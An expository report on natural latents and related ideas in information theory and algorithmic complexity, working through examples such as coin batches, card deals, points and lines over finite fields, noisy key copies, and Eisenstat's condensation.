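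The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch has no redundancy error, the inequality above gives a tighter bound of 0.058 bits. The actual value is about 0.041 bits.

The median is not a natural latent, though. It accounts for less than one of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. Given the median, they still share about 2.9 bits, because a batch with 900 heads makes another batch with about 900 heads much more likely than one with 600.

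The bias has the opposite fault, because no finite batch determines all of its infinitely many digits. Its entropy given a batch is therefore infinite. In a similar example with a die, Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to be an approximate natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the second 500, because both halves give nearly the same estimate of it. To satisfy the approximate definition, we have to round the bias.

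Suppose we divide the range of possible frequencies of heads into ten equal intervals and use the interval containing the first batch's frequency as the latent. Its mediation error is about 1.0 bits and its redundancy error is about 0.44 bits. Narrower intervals reduce the mediation error but increase the redundancy error, because the second batch's frequency more often falls in a different interval. Longer batches share more information, but with this kind of rounding the sum of the two errors never falls much below one bit. The guarantee is useful when the shared information is much larger than one bit.

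### Temperature

An intuitive example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. The observables are the exact states of separate chunks of the gas, each containing a great many particles. Measuring any one chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is approximately redundant. Chaotic motion destroys other correlations between distant chunks, so they should be approximately independent once the temperature is known. Neighbouring chunks still affect each other directly, so the chunks have to be some distance apart.

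Wentworth and Lorell do not calculate the errors for this example. The temperature needs rounding, as the coin's bias does, but the rounding should matter little here. A chunk of 10^18 particles determines the temperature to roughly one part in a billion, so two chunks could share about 30 bits of information about it. An error of a bit or so would be small in comparison.

Which quantities are natural latents depends on the parts chosen. If two gases push against opposite sides of a movable piston, they settle at the same pressure but can keep different temperatures. Pressure is then a natural latent for the two gases, while separate chunks of the same gas share both pressure and temperature.

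The observables can also be states of one system at different times. Suppose a random process almost always preserves one component of its state over a long interval and loses all information about the rest. The early and late states both reveal that component and are approximately independent given it, so it is an approximate natural latent between them.

### When a natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists if and only if there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) always holds and the observables are independent given this shared value. In the card game, the shared value is the suit. If we list the probabilities of all pairs of cards in a 52-by-52 table, sorted by suit, they form four 13-by-13 blocks, with zeros everywhere else. The table of any distribution with an exact natural latent can be sorted into blocks this way. Each value of X₁ and each value of X₂ belongs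 to only one block, the two variables are independent within a block, and the block's label is the natural latent.

The exact natural latent exists only because some pairs of cards have zero probability. Suppose the dealer draws the second card from the whole pack 1% of the time. Every pair is then possible, so only a constant is exactly redundant. But the cards are still strongly related, so a constant does not mediate between them, and there is no exact natural latent. The suit of the first card is still an approximate natural latent, because it mediates exactly and the second card determines it to within about 0.08 bits.

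*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) relates the two conditions to older measures of common information. The Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable that each observable determines exactly. Wyner's common information is the least information a mediator can carry about the observables. The mutual information lies between them, and an exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal. All three are two bits with a careful dealer. With the careless dealer, the Gács–Körner value is zero, the mutual information is about 1.92 bits, and Wyner's value is between 1.92 and 2 bits.

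Generic distributions have no exact natural latent, and neither does any non-degenerate Gaussian distribution. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) gives the example of two people watching the same room through cameras in opposite corners. One percent noise is enough to rule out an exact natural latent over the two feeds, even though the contents of the room ought to be one.

In practice, someone has to decide how large an error to accept, as with sophistication. The choice matters less here because the guarantee weakens in proportion to the errors, with no cut-off where the answer suddenly changes.

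### What the theorem takes as given

The theorem needs a joint distribution for the observables, and a single object does not provide one. The proof also treats both agents' latents as random variables with one joint distribution, although Alice's model does not contain Bob's latent. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* notes that some readers may find this philosophically suspect, and suggests replacing the variables with individual objects and entropy with Kolmogorov complexity. In the exact case, Alice's latent is a function of X₁, so Bob's model already assigns probabilities to its values and the problem does not arise.

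The agents must also make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that near agreement, as measured by KL divergence, is not enough. In its example, a channel carries a random million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the output equals the input, and assigns probability 2^−50 to the output being unrelated noise. Bob reverses these two probabilities.

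Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is a constant because he sees almost nothing for a latent to explain. Both are natural to within about a billionth of a bit. Their latents differ by a million bits, even though the KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction.

Alice and Bob arguably do not nearly agree, since each is almost certain that the other is wrong. The example also requires a divergence of at least about 20 bits for a message of this length, because with a smaller divergence the latents would no longer be close to natural. It therefore does not rule out a guarantee for agents whose predictions differ by a hundredth of a bit.

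A possible repair is to construct the latent by resampling each observable from its distribution given the others. Alice and Bob still disagree about which values the latent is likely to take, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observables. The general bound for this construction gets worse as the number of observables grows.

Finally, the agents must agree on how to divide the world into observables. Wentworth and Lorell usually think of parts separated in space or time, but the mathematics works for any division. Suppose we divide the card game differently, letting X₁ be the suits of both cards and X₂ their ranks. These are independent, so the natural latent is a constant, although the game and its probabilities are unchanged.

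The size of the parts also matters. If each flip of a coin with unknown bias is a separate observable, a redundant latent would have to be determined by each flip alone, and only a constant meets that condition. A constant doesn't mediate, because each flip is evidence about the bias and so about the other flips. Grouping the flips into two large batches allows a useful latent to be approximately redundant.

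### Whether each atom shows that an animal is a dog

The fact that an animal is a dog seems to be an abstraction over its atoms, but it can't be inferred from any single atom, since an atom in the same state could just as well belong to a cat or an elephant. The information is in the arrangement of many atoms, so redundancy fails. Critics have argued that it fails for many ordinary abstractions for the same reason.

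The usual reply is to use larger chunks as the observables, which helps in some cases but not in every case. A face, a patch of fur or a cell with its DNA can be enough to identify the species. But in a precisely engineered molecular-scale machine, the position of one arm may be compatible with several quite different operations, so no small part is enough to determine what the machine is doing.

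Proponents of natural latents accept that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions. They want a condition under which a random 2% of a dog's atoms is enough to recognise the dog. The obvious formulation fails because a message can be encoded so that one can recover it from any 2% of the variables but learn nothing about it from any single variable. Such codes need extremely large variables, so limiting the variables' size might fix the formulation, but this was only a conjecture.

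Using larger chunks also changes which latent is natural. Two cells from the same dog share almost all of its genome. If we know only that the animal is a dog, we can still predict the genes in one cell from those in the other, so "dog" is redundant over the cells but does not mediate between them. A natural latent over the cells would have to contain most of the genome.

To get the general concept of a dog, we can instead take two large random samples of dogs as the observables. A single dog would not be enough, because it might be atypical, for example by having three legs. Either sample gives a good estimate of the general properties of dogs, so these properties play the same role as the bias of the coin. But whoever draws the samples must already know which animals are dogs. Clustering algorithms deal with this circularity by alternately assigning animals to groups and re-estimating the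 properties of each group until nothing changes. They usually have only a few possible end points, but the one they reach can depend on where they start.

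## Natural latents for individual strings

The proof that a mediator determines anything redundant relies mainly on the chain rule, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* notes that the proof for random variables also works, almost unchanged, for individual strings. John Wentworth and David Lorell give a version for strings in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*. A Solomonoff inductor is an ideal predictor that considers every program able to reproduce its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Wentworth and Lorell ask how two such predictors could mean the same thing by "one of those" after pointing at only one or two examples.

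### Both conditions in terms of programs

Suppose a universal machine prints each of the strings x₁, …, xₙ from two inputs, a latent Λ that is the same for all of them and a string φᵢ specific to xᵢ. Λ satisfies mediation if Λ and some φ₁, …, φₙ together are at most ε bits longer than the shortest inputs that produce all the strings in this way. It satisfies redundancy if, for each i, Λ and some φᵢ together are at most ε bits longer than the shortest pair of inputs that produces xᵢ alone. The φᵢ may differ between the two conditions.

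For example, take three strings that begin with the same random 1,000-bit key and each continue with 500 random bits of their own. Each string has a complexity of 1,500 bits, and their joint complexity is 2,500 bits. If Λ contains the key, the joint description takes 1,000 + 3 × 500 = 2,500 bits and each single description takes 1,500, so Λ is a natural latent.

If Λ also contains the 500 bits that belong only to x₁, the joint description does not get longer, but describing x₂ now takes 2,000 bits, so redundancy fails. If Λ contains only half the key, each single description still takes 1,500 bits, but the joint description includes the other half three times and takes 3,500 bits, so mediation fails.

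### The theorem and its proof

Let Λ satisfy mediation to within ε bits, and let Λ′ satisfy redundancy to within ε′ bits for the same strings. Then

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where x stands for all the strings together. As in the probabilistic theory, it follows that any two natural latents for the same strings are easy to compute from each other.

Two strings are enough to show how the proof works. We can always describe both in about K(x₁,x₂) bits by putting the shortest program for the pair into Λ and letting φᵢ say which of the two to print. A latent that satisfies mediation can't do much worse than this. Since K(Λ) is at most about the length of Λ, and K(xᵢ|Λ) at most about the length of φᵢ,

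K(Λ) + K(x₁|Λ) + K(x₂|Λ) ≤ K(x₁,x₂) + ε,

up to logarithmic terms. The two strings are therefore nearly independent given Λ.

Redundancy means that Λ′ can be computed from either string with little extra information. Λ′ and φ′₁ together form a nearly shortest program for x₁. A string has few such programs, so about ε′ extra bits are enough to identify the right one. K(Λ′|x₁) is therefore at most about ε′, and so is K(Λ′|x₂).

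Suppose that Λ′ contains k bits that Λ lacks. Since x₁ determines Λ′ to within about ε′ bits, a description of x₁ given Λ must include all but about ε′ of those k bits. The same is true of x₂. Separate descriptions of the two strings therefore repeat at least about k − 2ε′ bits that a joint description needs to include only once. The strings are independent given Λ to within ε bits, so this repetition can be at most about ε bits, and k is at most about ε + 2ε′.

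Wentworth and Lorell reach the same result with diagrams, in which an arrow from one string to another means that the first is used to describe the second. A diagram's error is the sum of each string's complexity given the strings that point to it, minus the joint complexity of all the strings. The proof starts from x₁ ← Λ → x₂, attaches a copy of Λ′ to each end, and then removes x₁ and x₂, which leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′. For this diagram, K(Λ′|Λ) appears twice in the sum but only once in the joint complexity, so a small error means that K(Λ′|Λ) is small.

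These diagrams are an algorithmic counterpart of Bayesian networks, which show how random variables depend on one another. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) had already developed such a counterpart to infer causes from similarities between single objects, such as two texts. *Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov* identifies an approximate form of the algorithmic Markov condition as the basis of the theorem.

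### What the strings replace

The algorithmic version removes one weakness of the probabilistic theorem. In the earlier example of a channel carrying a million-bit message, Alice and Bob had completely different natural latents because they disagreed about what the channel would probably do. In the algorithmic version, both have the actual input and output. The message is a natural latent for both observers if the two strings are equal, and the empty string is one for both if the output is unrelated noise.

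The theorem still needs at least two strings. With only one, mediation and redundancy become the same condition, and we can satisfy it by cutting the shortest program for x into Λ and φ at any point. The empty string and the whole program then both count as natural latents, although they share no information.

The division into strings must also be given in advance, because the natural latent depends on it. Let r be a random string of 1,000 bits, and consider the 2,000-bit string rr. If we cut it in the middle, the natural latent of the two halves is r. If we instead put the odd-position bits in one string and the even-position bits in the other, the two strings are independent and their natural latent is empty.

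A natural latent Λ for several strings is also a natural latent for any two of them, because strings that are jointly independent given Λ are also pairwise independent given Λ, and each string still determines Λ. So a natural latent can exist only if no two strings share information that the others lack. If two of the three strings in the first example also had 200 random bits in common, no natural latent would exist for all three.

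Changing the machine increases the errors ε and ε′, because Wentworth and Lorell include in them the length of the program that simulates one machine on another. If that program is 500 bits long, the theorem still guarantees close agreement about a 100,000-bit latent, but nothing useful about a 300-bit one.

The logarithmic term can hide small latents even if both observers use the same machine. For example, two batches of 1,000 coin flips share about 3.9 bits, which is less than the logarithm of their length, so at this precision the coin's bias is indistinguishable from an empty latent.

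Finding a natural latent may be infeasible even when it is large. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* gives the example of a text and its encrypted version. If the encryption is secure, no efficient test can detect that the two are related without the key. Yet the text is almost a natural latent for the pair, since it can be computed from the encrypted version and a few hundred bits for the key.

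### Ordering an unfamiliar drink

In the post's main example, a customer in a foreign bar points at another patron's drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a picture on the menu to check, then brings a drink that matches what the customer expected. This could easily go wrong. If the customer sorted drinks by colour and the bartender by alcohol content, the customer might point at a blue drink and receive a pink one of the same strength.

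Wentworth and Lorell assume that the customer and the bartender have observed the same drinks and already divide the world into individual drinks, which Wentworth and Lorell call their "most egregious simplification". Each drink is a string. If the bar serves only vodka, the customer and the bartender each look for a natural latent over all the glasses they have seen. By the theorem, each latent is easy to compute from the other. The bartender makes a new glass from his latent and fresh random detail, and the customer can describe it just as briefly using hers.

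With several kinds of drink, the customer and the bartender both look for a grouping in which each group has a natural latent and different groups are independent. In the post's example, eight drinks form the groups {1, 2, 5, 7}, {3, 4} and {6, 8}. If such a grouping exists, it is unique, because drinks in the same group share information (each determines the group's latent) and drinks in different groups share none. So when the customer points at drink 7, the bartender knows which group she means. Wentworth and Lorell do not work out how the grouping behaves when drinks in different groups share a little information.

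Real drinks would not form independent groups, since beer and wine are both liquids, contain alcohol and come in glasses. The proposed remedy is to give the machine a database of background knowledge both parties have, and to count only the information the drinks share beyond it. Wentworth and Lorell say this is the main reason to expect such simple structures in a complicated world.

The grouping then depends on what the database contains. If it leaves out what a glass is, beer and wine belong to the same group because both come in glasses. If it includes everything that beers have in common, the beers share nothing further and no longer form a group. Two people can agree on the categories only if they first agree on what background knowledge to assume. Wentworth and Lorell suspect that natural latents organise this knowledge too, which might help people agree on it, but they do not prove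 this.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, raised another difficulty in a review of the post. Useful categories also depend on what an agent cares about. Someone with a nut allergy, for example, has good reason to classify drinks by whether they contain nuts, even if that is a tiny part of each drink's description. Kosoy thinks rate-distortion theory might capture some of this, since it allows some errors to be weighted more heavily than others.

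### Testing Kosoy's construction

Kosoy found the theorem encouraging because it suggests that natural latents are not just a by-product of thinking in Bayesian networks. Her main criticism is that the post does not prove that these algorithmic latents exist in any rigorous example. As a possible example, she conjectured that if a complex program Λ halts on every input and is run on long random strings φ₁, …, φₙ, then with high probability Λ is a natural latent for the outputs x₁, …, xₙ.

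The conjecture is true for some programs. If Λ prints a random 1,000-bit key and then copies its input, the outputs look like the three strings at the start of this section. Anyone can read the key off each output, and the outputs have nothing else in common.

It fails if the program combines the key with the input by exclusive or (XOR), which flips the bits of φᵢ where the key has a one. Let the key and each input have 1,000 random bits. Each output is then a random string of 1,000 bits that contains no information about the key. Describing one output through Λ takes 2,000 bits instead of 1,000, so redundancy fails. Describing ten outputs this way takes 11,000 bits instead of 10,000, so mediation fails too. The outputs are independent, and their natural latent is the empty string.

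Less artificial programs can fail for the same reason. Suppose Λ contains the bias of a coin, written to 1,000 random binary digits, and uses random bits to simulate tosses of that coin. A million tosses reveal only about the first ten digits of the bias, so nearly all of the information in Λ is missing from each output.

Given the program, the outputs are always independent, because the inputs are. The conjecture therefore holds, up to small changes in the program, exactly when each output alone is enough to recover the program. Kosoy's requirements that Λ be complex and halt on every input don't guarantee recoverability, but adding it as a third requirement would repair the conjecture. The program that copies its key is a rigorous example, so it also answers her criticism.

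Kosoy also sees a likely connection with sophistication. Redundancy requires Λ and φᵢ to form a nearly shortest description of xᵢ, and the same condition makes a function a sufficient model of xᵢ. The definition of sophistication requires the function to halt on every input, but the post does not require this of Λ. An empty Λ satisfies redundancy for any strings, but it fails mediation whenever the strings share information.

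### When shared information is not a shared string

For two strings x and y, mutual information limits how complex a natural latent can be. If both strings determine z, knowing z removes exactly K(z) bits from the information they share:

I(x:y|z) = I(x:y) − K(z),

at logarithmic precision. Mediation requires the left-hand side to be near zero, so a natural latent is a string that both x and y determine and whose complexity is about I(x:y).

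Mathematicians studied such strings long before the work on natural latents. In *On common information*, Muchnik (1998) reports that his father, A. A. Muchnik, asked whether one can always "materialize" the mutual information of two strings as a third string. Péter Gács and János Körner had shown in 1973, with probabilistic methods, that this is not always possible, and the younger Muchnik found a simpler proof based on complexity.

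Some pairs of strings have a natural latent. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (Shen, 2011) gives the example of overlapping pieces of a random string. Let x be the first 200 bits of a random 300-bit string and y the last 200. Each has a complexity of 200 bits, the pair has 300, and the mutual information is 100 bits. Both contain the middle 100 bits, which are a natural latent.

A random line and a random point on it have the same complexities but no such latent. Both lie in the plane over a finite field with 2^100 elements, which is a set of numbers in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The line v = au + b has a slope a and an intercept b of 100 bits each, so its complexity is 200 bits. The point has two coordinates of 100 bits each, so its complexity is also 200 bits. Once we know the line, the point's first coordinate c determines its second, d = ac + b. The pair therefore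 has a complexity of 300 bits, and the mutual information is again 100 bits.

Suppose some string z of 100 bits were a natural latent for the point and the line. Given z, each would have 100 bits left and the pair would have 200. So there would be about 2^100 candidate points and 2^100 candidate lines, and the point would lie on the line in about 2^200 pairs. Nearly every candidate point would then have to lie on nearly every candidate line. This is impossible, since only one line passes through any two different points.

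We can bound the number of such pairs among M points and M lines. A line through *d* of the points contains about *d*²/2 pairs of points, and no pair of points lies on two lines. There are about M²/2 pairs of points, so the average of *d*² over the lines is at most about M. The average line therefore passes through at most about √M of the points, which gives at most about M√M incident point-line pairs. For M = 2^100, this limit is 2^150, far below the 2^200 required.

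The same count rules out smaller common strings as well. Chernov, Muchnik and colleagues, in *Upper semi-lattice of binary strings*, prove that every string z satisfies

K(z) ≤ 2K(z|x) + 2K(z|y),

up to a logarithmic term. If five extra bits are enough to compute z from the point, and five from the line, then z has a complexity of at most about 20 bits.

### How close a latent can come

An approximate natural latent might still be useful, so the table compares several candidates for the point and the line. The mediation error is the number of bits wasted in describing both objects through the latent. The redundancy error is the number of bits wasted in describing either object alone, whichever number is larger.

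| Latent | Complexity | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| The point | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| The slope of the line | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A string built from a subfield | 150 | 50 | 50 |

The last row relies on a field of 2^100 elements containing a smaller field of 2^50 elements, which lets us write each element as a pair of 50-bit numbers. Romashchenko (2025), in *Algebraic Barriers to Halving Algorithmic Information Quantities in Correlated Strings*, recalls an earlier proof that such a field allows a latent of about 150 bits, with about 50 of those bits missing from each object. We can build one from half of the slope, half of the point's first coordinate and another 50-bit number. The remaining information describes a random point on a random line over the smaller field. This point and line share 50 bits, which again no string captures.

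The counting argument of Chernov and colleagues implies that a latent with redundancy error r has a mediation error of at least about 100 − r. Measured by the sum of the two errors, then, no latent does better than the empty string or a full copy of one of the objects.

The result in the last row depends on the arithmetic of the field. Romashchenko proves that if the field's number of elements is a prime near 2^100, no string has the properties in that row. The complexities of the point, the line and the pair are the same in both fields, so they do not determine how much of the shared information a third string can capture.

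*Algorithmic statistics, prediction and machine learning* (2015) notes that the point, the line and the pair are all stochastic. Anyone can produce such a pair by choosing a, b and c with coin tosses, whereas simple random processes hardly ever produce non-stochastic strings.

Two objects can share almost all their information even if there is no nontrivial string that both determine. Chernov and colleagues prove this for random orthogonal subspaces over a large enough finite field. In a space of 21 dimensions, two orthogonal subspaces of 10 dimensions share 10/11 of their information, but any string that is easy to compute from each subspace separately has almost no complexity.

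Muchnik shows that for any sufficiently complex string x, there is a string y that has about the same complexity and shares about half of x's information, but the pair has no natural latent. If x has 1,000 bits, any string that contains 500 bits of information about each of x and y must have a complexity of about 750 bits. The proof chooses y specially for x, so it does not show that typical pairs lack a natural latent.

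### Milder failures

Gács and Körner studied long sequences of independent pairs of random variables. Two people each see one side of every pair and try to compute the same string without talking. The Gács–Körner common information is the greatest number of random bits per pair that both can extract. In *Chain Independence and Common Information*, Makarychev and Makarychev (2012) give a new proof that the two people can extract nothing unless the table of joint probabilities divides into blocks, like the table for the careful card dealer.

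The careless dealer's table does not divide, so the two players cannot extract any shared information from those deals, however long they play. The first player's list of suits is still an approximate latent for the two sequences.

Razenshteyn (2011), in *Common information revisited*, proves a quantitative version of the theorem by looking for one message common to both players and one additional message for each player. The common message must be enough to reconstruct x when combined with the first player's message, and y when combined with the second player's. This is the same arrangement as a latent Λ with φ₁ and φ₂.

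In another example from Chernov and colleagues, x consists of 1,000 pairs of random 1,000-bit blocks, and y contains one randomly selected block from each pair. Each selected block is easy to compute from either string alone, since we only have to state its position. But no string that is easy to compute from each of x and y contains all such common strings. Computing y from x takes 1,000 extra bits to say which blocks to select, which is too many at logarithmic precision. So x and y have no natural latent in the strict sense. With a tolerance of 1,000 bits, y itself is a natural latent, and the error is only about 0.1% of the information x and y share.

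### Reaching a shared string by talking

If Alice has the line and Bob has the point, they can still obtain a shared string by communicating. *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (2017) concludes that two people can extract the mutual information of their strings by interacting, even where computing separately fails. If Alice announces the slope a, Bob can compute the intercept b = d − ac. Both then know b, whose length of 100 bits exactly equals the mutual information of the line and the point. Someone who overhears the slope learns nothing about b.

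But if Bob speaks first and announces c, Alice can compute d, and they then share d instead of b. The strings b and d are independent, so which 100 bits they share depends entirely on who speaks first.

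## The two accounts applied to the same data

An algorithmic sufficient statistic and a natural latent can keep very different parts of the same data. Four small examples show when they agree and differ. The figures are this report's own calculations from the definitions, and they omit constants that depend on the programming language.

### 2,000 flips of one coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 1,400 times in 2,000 flips, and the record has no other pattern. Its minimal model is the set of all 2,000-bit strings with 1,400 ones. Given the length, stating the count takes about 11 bits, since there are 2,001 possible counts. Specifying the record's position in that set takes about 1,757 more, for a total of about 1,768. Using the set of all 2,000-bit strings instead would take 2,000 bits, about 232 more.

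To look for a natural latent, we can split the record into halves of 1,000 flips and assume that every bias was equally likely beforehand. The halves then share 3.9 bits of information, as calculated earlier for two such batches. The frequency of heads, grouped into one of ten intervals, is a rough natural latent with an entropy of 3.3 bits.

Both accounts therefore keep the frequency of heads, but at different levels of precision. The exact count is a bad natural latent. Knowing the number of heads in one half still leaves about 6.1 bits of uncertainty about the total, so redundancy fails. Mediation fails by about 5.1 bits, because once the total is fixed, an extra head in one half means one fewer in the other. Both errors are larger than the information the halves share.

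The gap narrows if we use probability distributions as models. Stating the bias to within one of 32 equal intervals takes five bits, and the codeword for the record then takes about 1,763 bits. The total is again 1,768, but the model is less than half as long. However, the logarithm of 2,000 is also about 11, so we can't use theorems that hold only to logarithmic precision to determine whether the minimal model has 11 bits or five.

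### A random string written twice

Let r be a random string of 1,000 bits, and let the data be rr. The minimal model is the set of all 2,000-bit strings whose second half repeats the first. Describing this set takes about 10 bits for the length plus a constant for the rule, and specifying the position of rr in it takes another 1,000 bits. The natural latent of the two halves is r.

The model and the latent have almost nothing in common. The model records that the string repeats but not what it repeats, so specifying r given the model still takes 1,000 bits. The latent contains all of r but not the fact that r occurs twice.

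The set {rr} is also a sufficient statistic, and it does specify r. The algorithmic account selects the simplest sufficient model, while the natural latent corresponds to the most complex one.

### Ten noisy copies of a key

Next, take a random 100-bit key and copy it ten times, with a 10% chance of flipping each bit. The data are the ten copies in a row, 1,000 bits in total. We can describe them by giving the key in 100 bits and the flips in about 47 bits per copy, which adds up to about 569 bits, and no description is noticeably shorter.

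A simpler model describes the whole process without specifying a key. It includes only the key's length, the number of copies and the error rate, and the codeword for the data then takes about 569 bits. Both models are sufficient, so the key counts as noise in the minimal one, like the random parameters discussed earlier.

The key mediates exactly between the copies because the flips in different copies are independent. Whether it is also redundant depends on the error rate and on which parts we compare.

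| Parts | Error rate | Bits shared by the two parts | Bits of the key that one part leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two single copies | 10% | 32 | 47 |
| Two groups of five copies | 10% | 92 | 4.3 |
| Two single copies | 1% | 86 | 8.1 |

At an error rate of 10%, the uncertainty about the key that remains after seeing one copy is greater than the information two copies share, so the key is not a useful natural latent over single copies. If the copies are put into groups of five, a majority vote within a group gets more than 99% of the key's bits right, and the key becomes a good approximate natural latent over the groups. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping because their error bounds grow with the number of observables.

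### Two strings and their XOR

Let a and b be independent random strings of 1,000 bits, and let c = a XOR b, which has a one wherever a and b differ. Any two of these strings determine the third, so together they have 3,000 bits but a complexity of 2,000. The minimal model is the set of all triples that obey the XOR rule. Describing this set takes about 10 bits plus a constant, and giving the triple's position in it takes 2,000. If the model were the set of all 3,000-bit strings, giving the position would take 1,000 more bits.

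The three strings have no natural latent. Any two of them are independent, so a string that can be computed from each alone has almost no complexity. Only an empty latent is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because describing the three strings separately takes 3,000 bits, while describing them together takes 2,000. Unlike any two of these strings, the point and the line shared 100 bits, though no latent could capture them.

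If the data is instead divided into a and the pair (b,c), the natural latent is a, since anyone who has b and c can compute it. Pairing the strings in the other two ways makes b or c the latent. Knowing one of these three latents doesn't help to find either of the others, but the minimal model is the same for every division.

### Rules and shared facts

The algorithmic account describes the rule that the object obeys and counts whatever the rule leaves open as noise, even if it appears in the data ten times. Natural latents capture the facts that the parts have in common, and these need not include the rule that connects the parts. The accounts nearly agree about the coin because its bias is both the rule for generating the flips and a fact that each half of the flips reveals.

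The difference comes from how the two accounts describe an object's parts. A two-part description gives the position of the whole object with a single number, so it can describe all the parts jointly. Mediation requires a separate description of each part given the latent.

If we impose the same requirement on algorithmic models, we need one model of 100-bit strings that fits every noisy copy, and we must encode each copy separately. With the set of all 100-bit strings as the model, the total is 1,000 bits. A distribution centred on the key takes 100 bits to describe, and the ten copies then take another 469. The second description is much shorter, so the key is now part of the model. The simple model of the whole process is no longer allowed, because it saves bits only by describing the copies together.

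By the same requirement, the model of the repeated string must include r, since describing the halves separately without r takes 2,000 bits. In the XOR example, a model can reach the minimum of 2,000 bits only if it contains both a and b. Such a model satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because a description of a through this model would also have to include b.

The line between a rule and a shared fact also depends on how much of the world the data includes. Suppose a rule is a random string of 1,000 bits and ten long objects obey it. If we can recover the rule from any one of them, the rule is a natural latent of the ten objects.

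### Moving the line

In both accounts, what counts as structure depends on background knowledge. Suppose everyone already knows the key, so any program may use it as input. Describing the ten copies then takes only the 469 bits for the flips. The model "noisy copies of this key" takes almost no bits to describe, and the key is part of neither the model nor the noise. The natural latent is empty because the copies share nothing except the key. If people knew 60 of the key's bits in advance, the natural latent over two groups of five copies would be roughly the other 40.

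Background knowledge can also create a natural latent. The strings b and c are independent, but someone who knows a can compute each from the other, so relative to a they have a natural latent of 1,000 bits. By contrast, knowing the XOR rule saves only a few bits in the model and leaves b and c independent.

We can also keep the key unknown but permit only models that are distributions of noisy copies of one particular key. The simplest sufficient model in this class contains the 100-bit key, so the algorithmic account agrees with the natural latent over groups of copies. Statisticians make a similar choice when they treat a parameter as a fixed unknown to estimate instead of averaging over its possible values. Either choice may be sensible, but the 1,000 bits of data don't favour one over the other.

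### What each account takes as given

The table lists what an observer must supply before each definition gives a result.

| | Algorithmic sufficient statistic | Natural latent of random variables | Natural latent of strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | A universal machine | None | A universal machine |
| Model class | Finite sets with a complete list of members, or an equivalent class | Any random variable with a joint distribution with the data | Any string |
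| Tolerance | A limit on wasted bits, usually a multiple of log n | Limits on the mediation and redundancy errors | The same two limits, plus a logarithmic term |
| Cut into parts | None | At least two observables | At least two strings |
| Distribution | None | One that all observers share | None |

The string version of natural latents needs neither a distribution nor a restricted class of models, but it relies heavily on how the data is divided into parts, as the XOR example shows. The algorithmic sufficient statistic doesn't require this division, but whether it treats the key as structure or noise depends on the model class.

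### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, also starts from data divided into parts, but it allows different parts to share different things. In *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) motivates the theory by noting that people can learn language from one another and that different neural networks learn representations that partly correspond.

Abram Demski's exposition, *Condensation* (2025), describes an information desk where clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk fetches. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, the equations should go in a notebook with both tags, because a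 visitor who asks about both subjects would otherwise receive the same material twice.

In the probabilistic version, the questions are random variables, called the givens, and the notebooks are latent variables. The score of a set of questions is the total entropy of the latents that bear on it, where a latent with narrower tags adds only the entropy that remains once the latents with broader tags are known. This score is always at least the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if it achieves this minimum for every set of questions.

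*Elementary condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A fair coin selects a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two equally likely words on that topic. A word contains two bits, one of which is the topic. If we store the three words separately, a question about two of them requires reading four bits, although their joint entropy is only three. If we store the topic once with tags for all three words, and the remaining bit of each word under its own tag, every question requires reading exactly as many bits as the entropy of the words it is about. If we tag the topic for only the second and third words, we must store both bits of the first word separately, and a question about the first two again requires reading four bits.

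The topic is also a natural latent of the three words. In general, we can turn a natural latent into a good condensation by tagging it for every part and storing the rest of each part separately. But condensation also covers data that have no natural latent. For example, when three strings share a key and two of them share another 200 bits, a condensation can store the 200 bits separately, with a tag for each of those two strings.

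### When two condensations match

Eisenstat proves that two nearly perfect condensations of the same givens must approximately correspond. The correspondence holds for everything stored at a given set of tags or at any broader set, taken together, but individual latents may still differ. In the example with three words, one observer might store a bit that distinguishes "cat" from "dog" or "hammer" from "saw" as the first word, depending on the topic. Another might store the XOR of that bit with the topic. Each bit determines the other only if we know the topic.

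Perfect condensation is a strong requirement because, given the latents with broader tags, each latent must be recoverable from any one of the givens it contributes to. The ten noisy copies do not meet this requirement. If we tag the key for all ten copies and store each copy's flips separately, answering a question about one copy takes 147 bits instead of 100. A question about five copies takes only about four bits more than necessary. The excess equals the uncertainty about the key that remains once we know the copies in question, which is also the key's redundancy error as a natural latent.

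Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) therefore relaxes the requirement. An almost perfect condensation has a limited number of latents, and we can recover each one from any sufficiently large set of the givens it contributes to. The latents must also be approximately independent, apart from what they share through latents with broader tags. In one example, the latents are the biases of several dice, and each observation is the sum of rolls of two of the dice. We can recover both biases from many sums, even though a single sum reveals very little about either die. The relaxed requirement helps with cases such as the dog and its atoms, where no single part is enough to identify the whole.

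Eisenstat expects the latents of two such condensations to match one-to-one if no two latents contribute to nearly the same givens. If some do, each latent in one condensation should still be determined by a small set of latents in the other. He describes these consequences informally and says the theory still needs less artificial examples.

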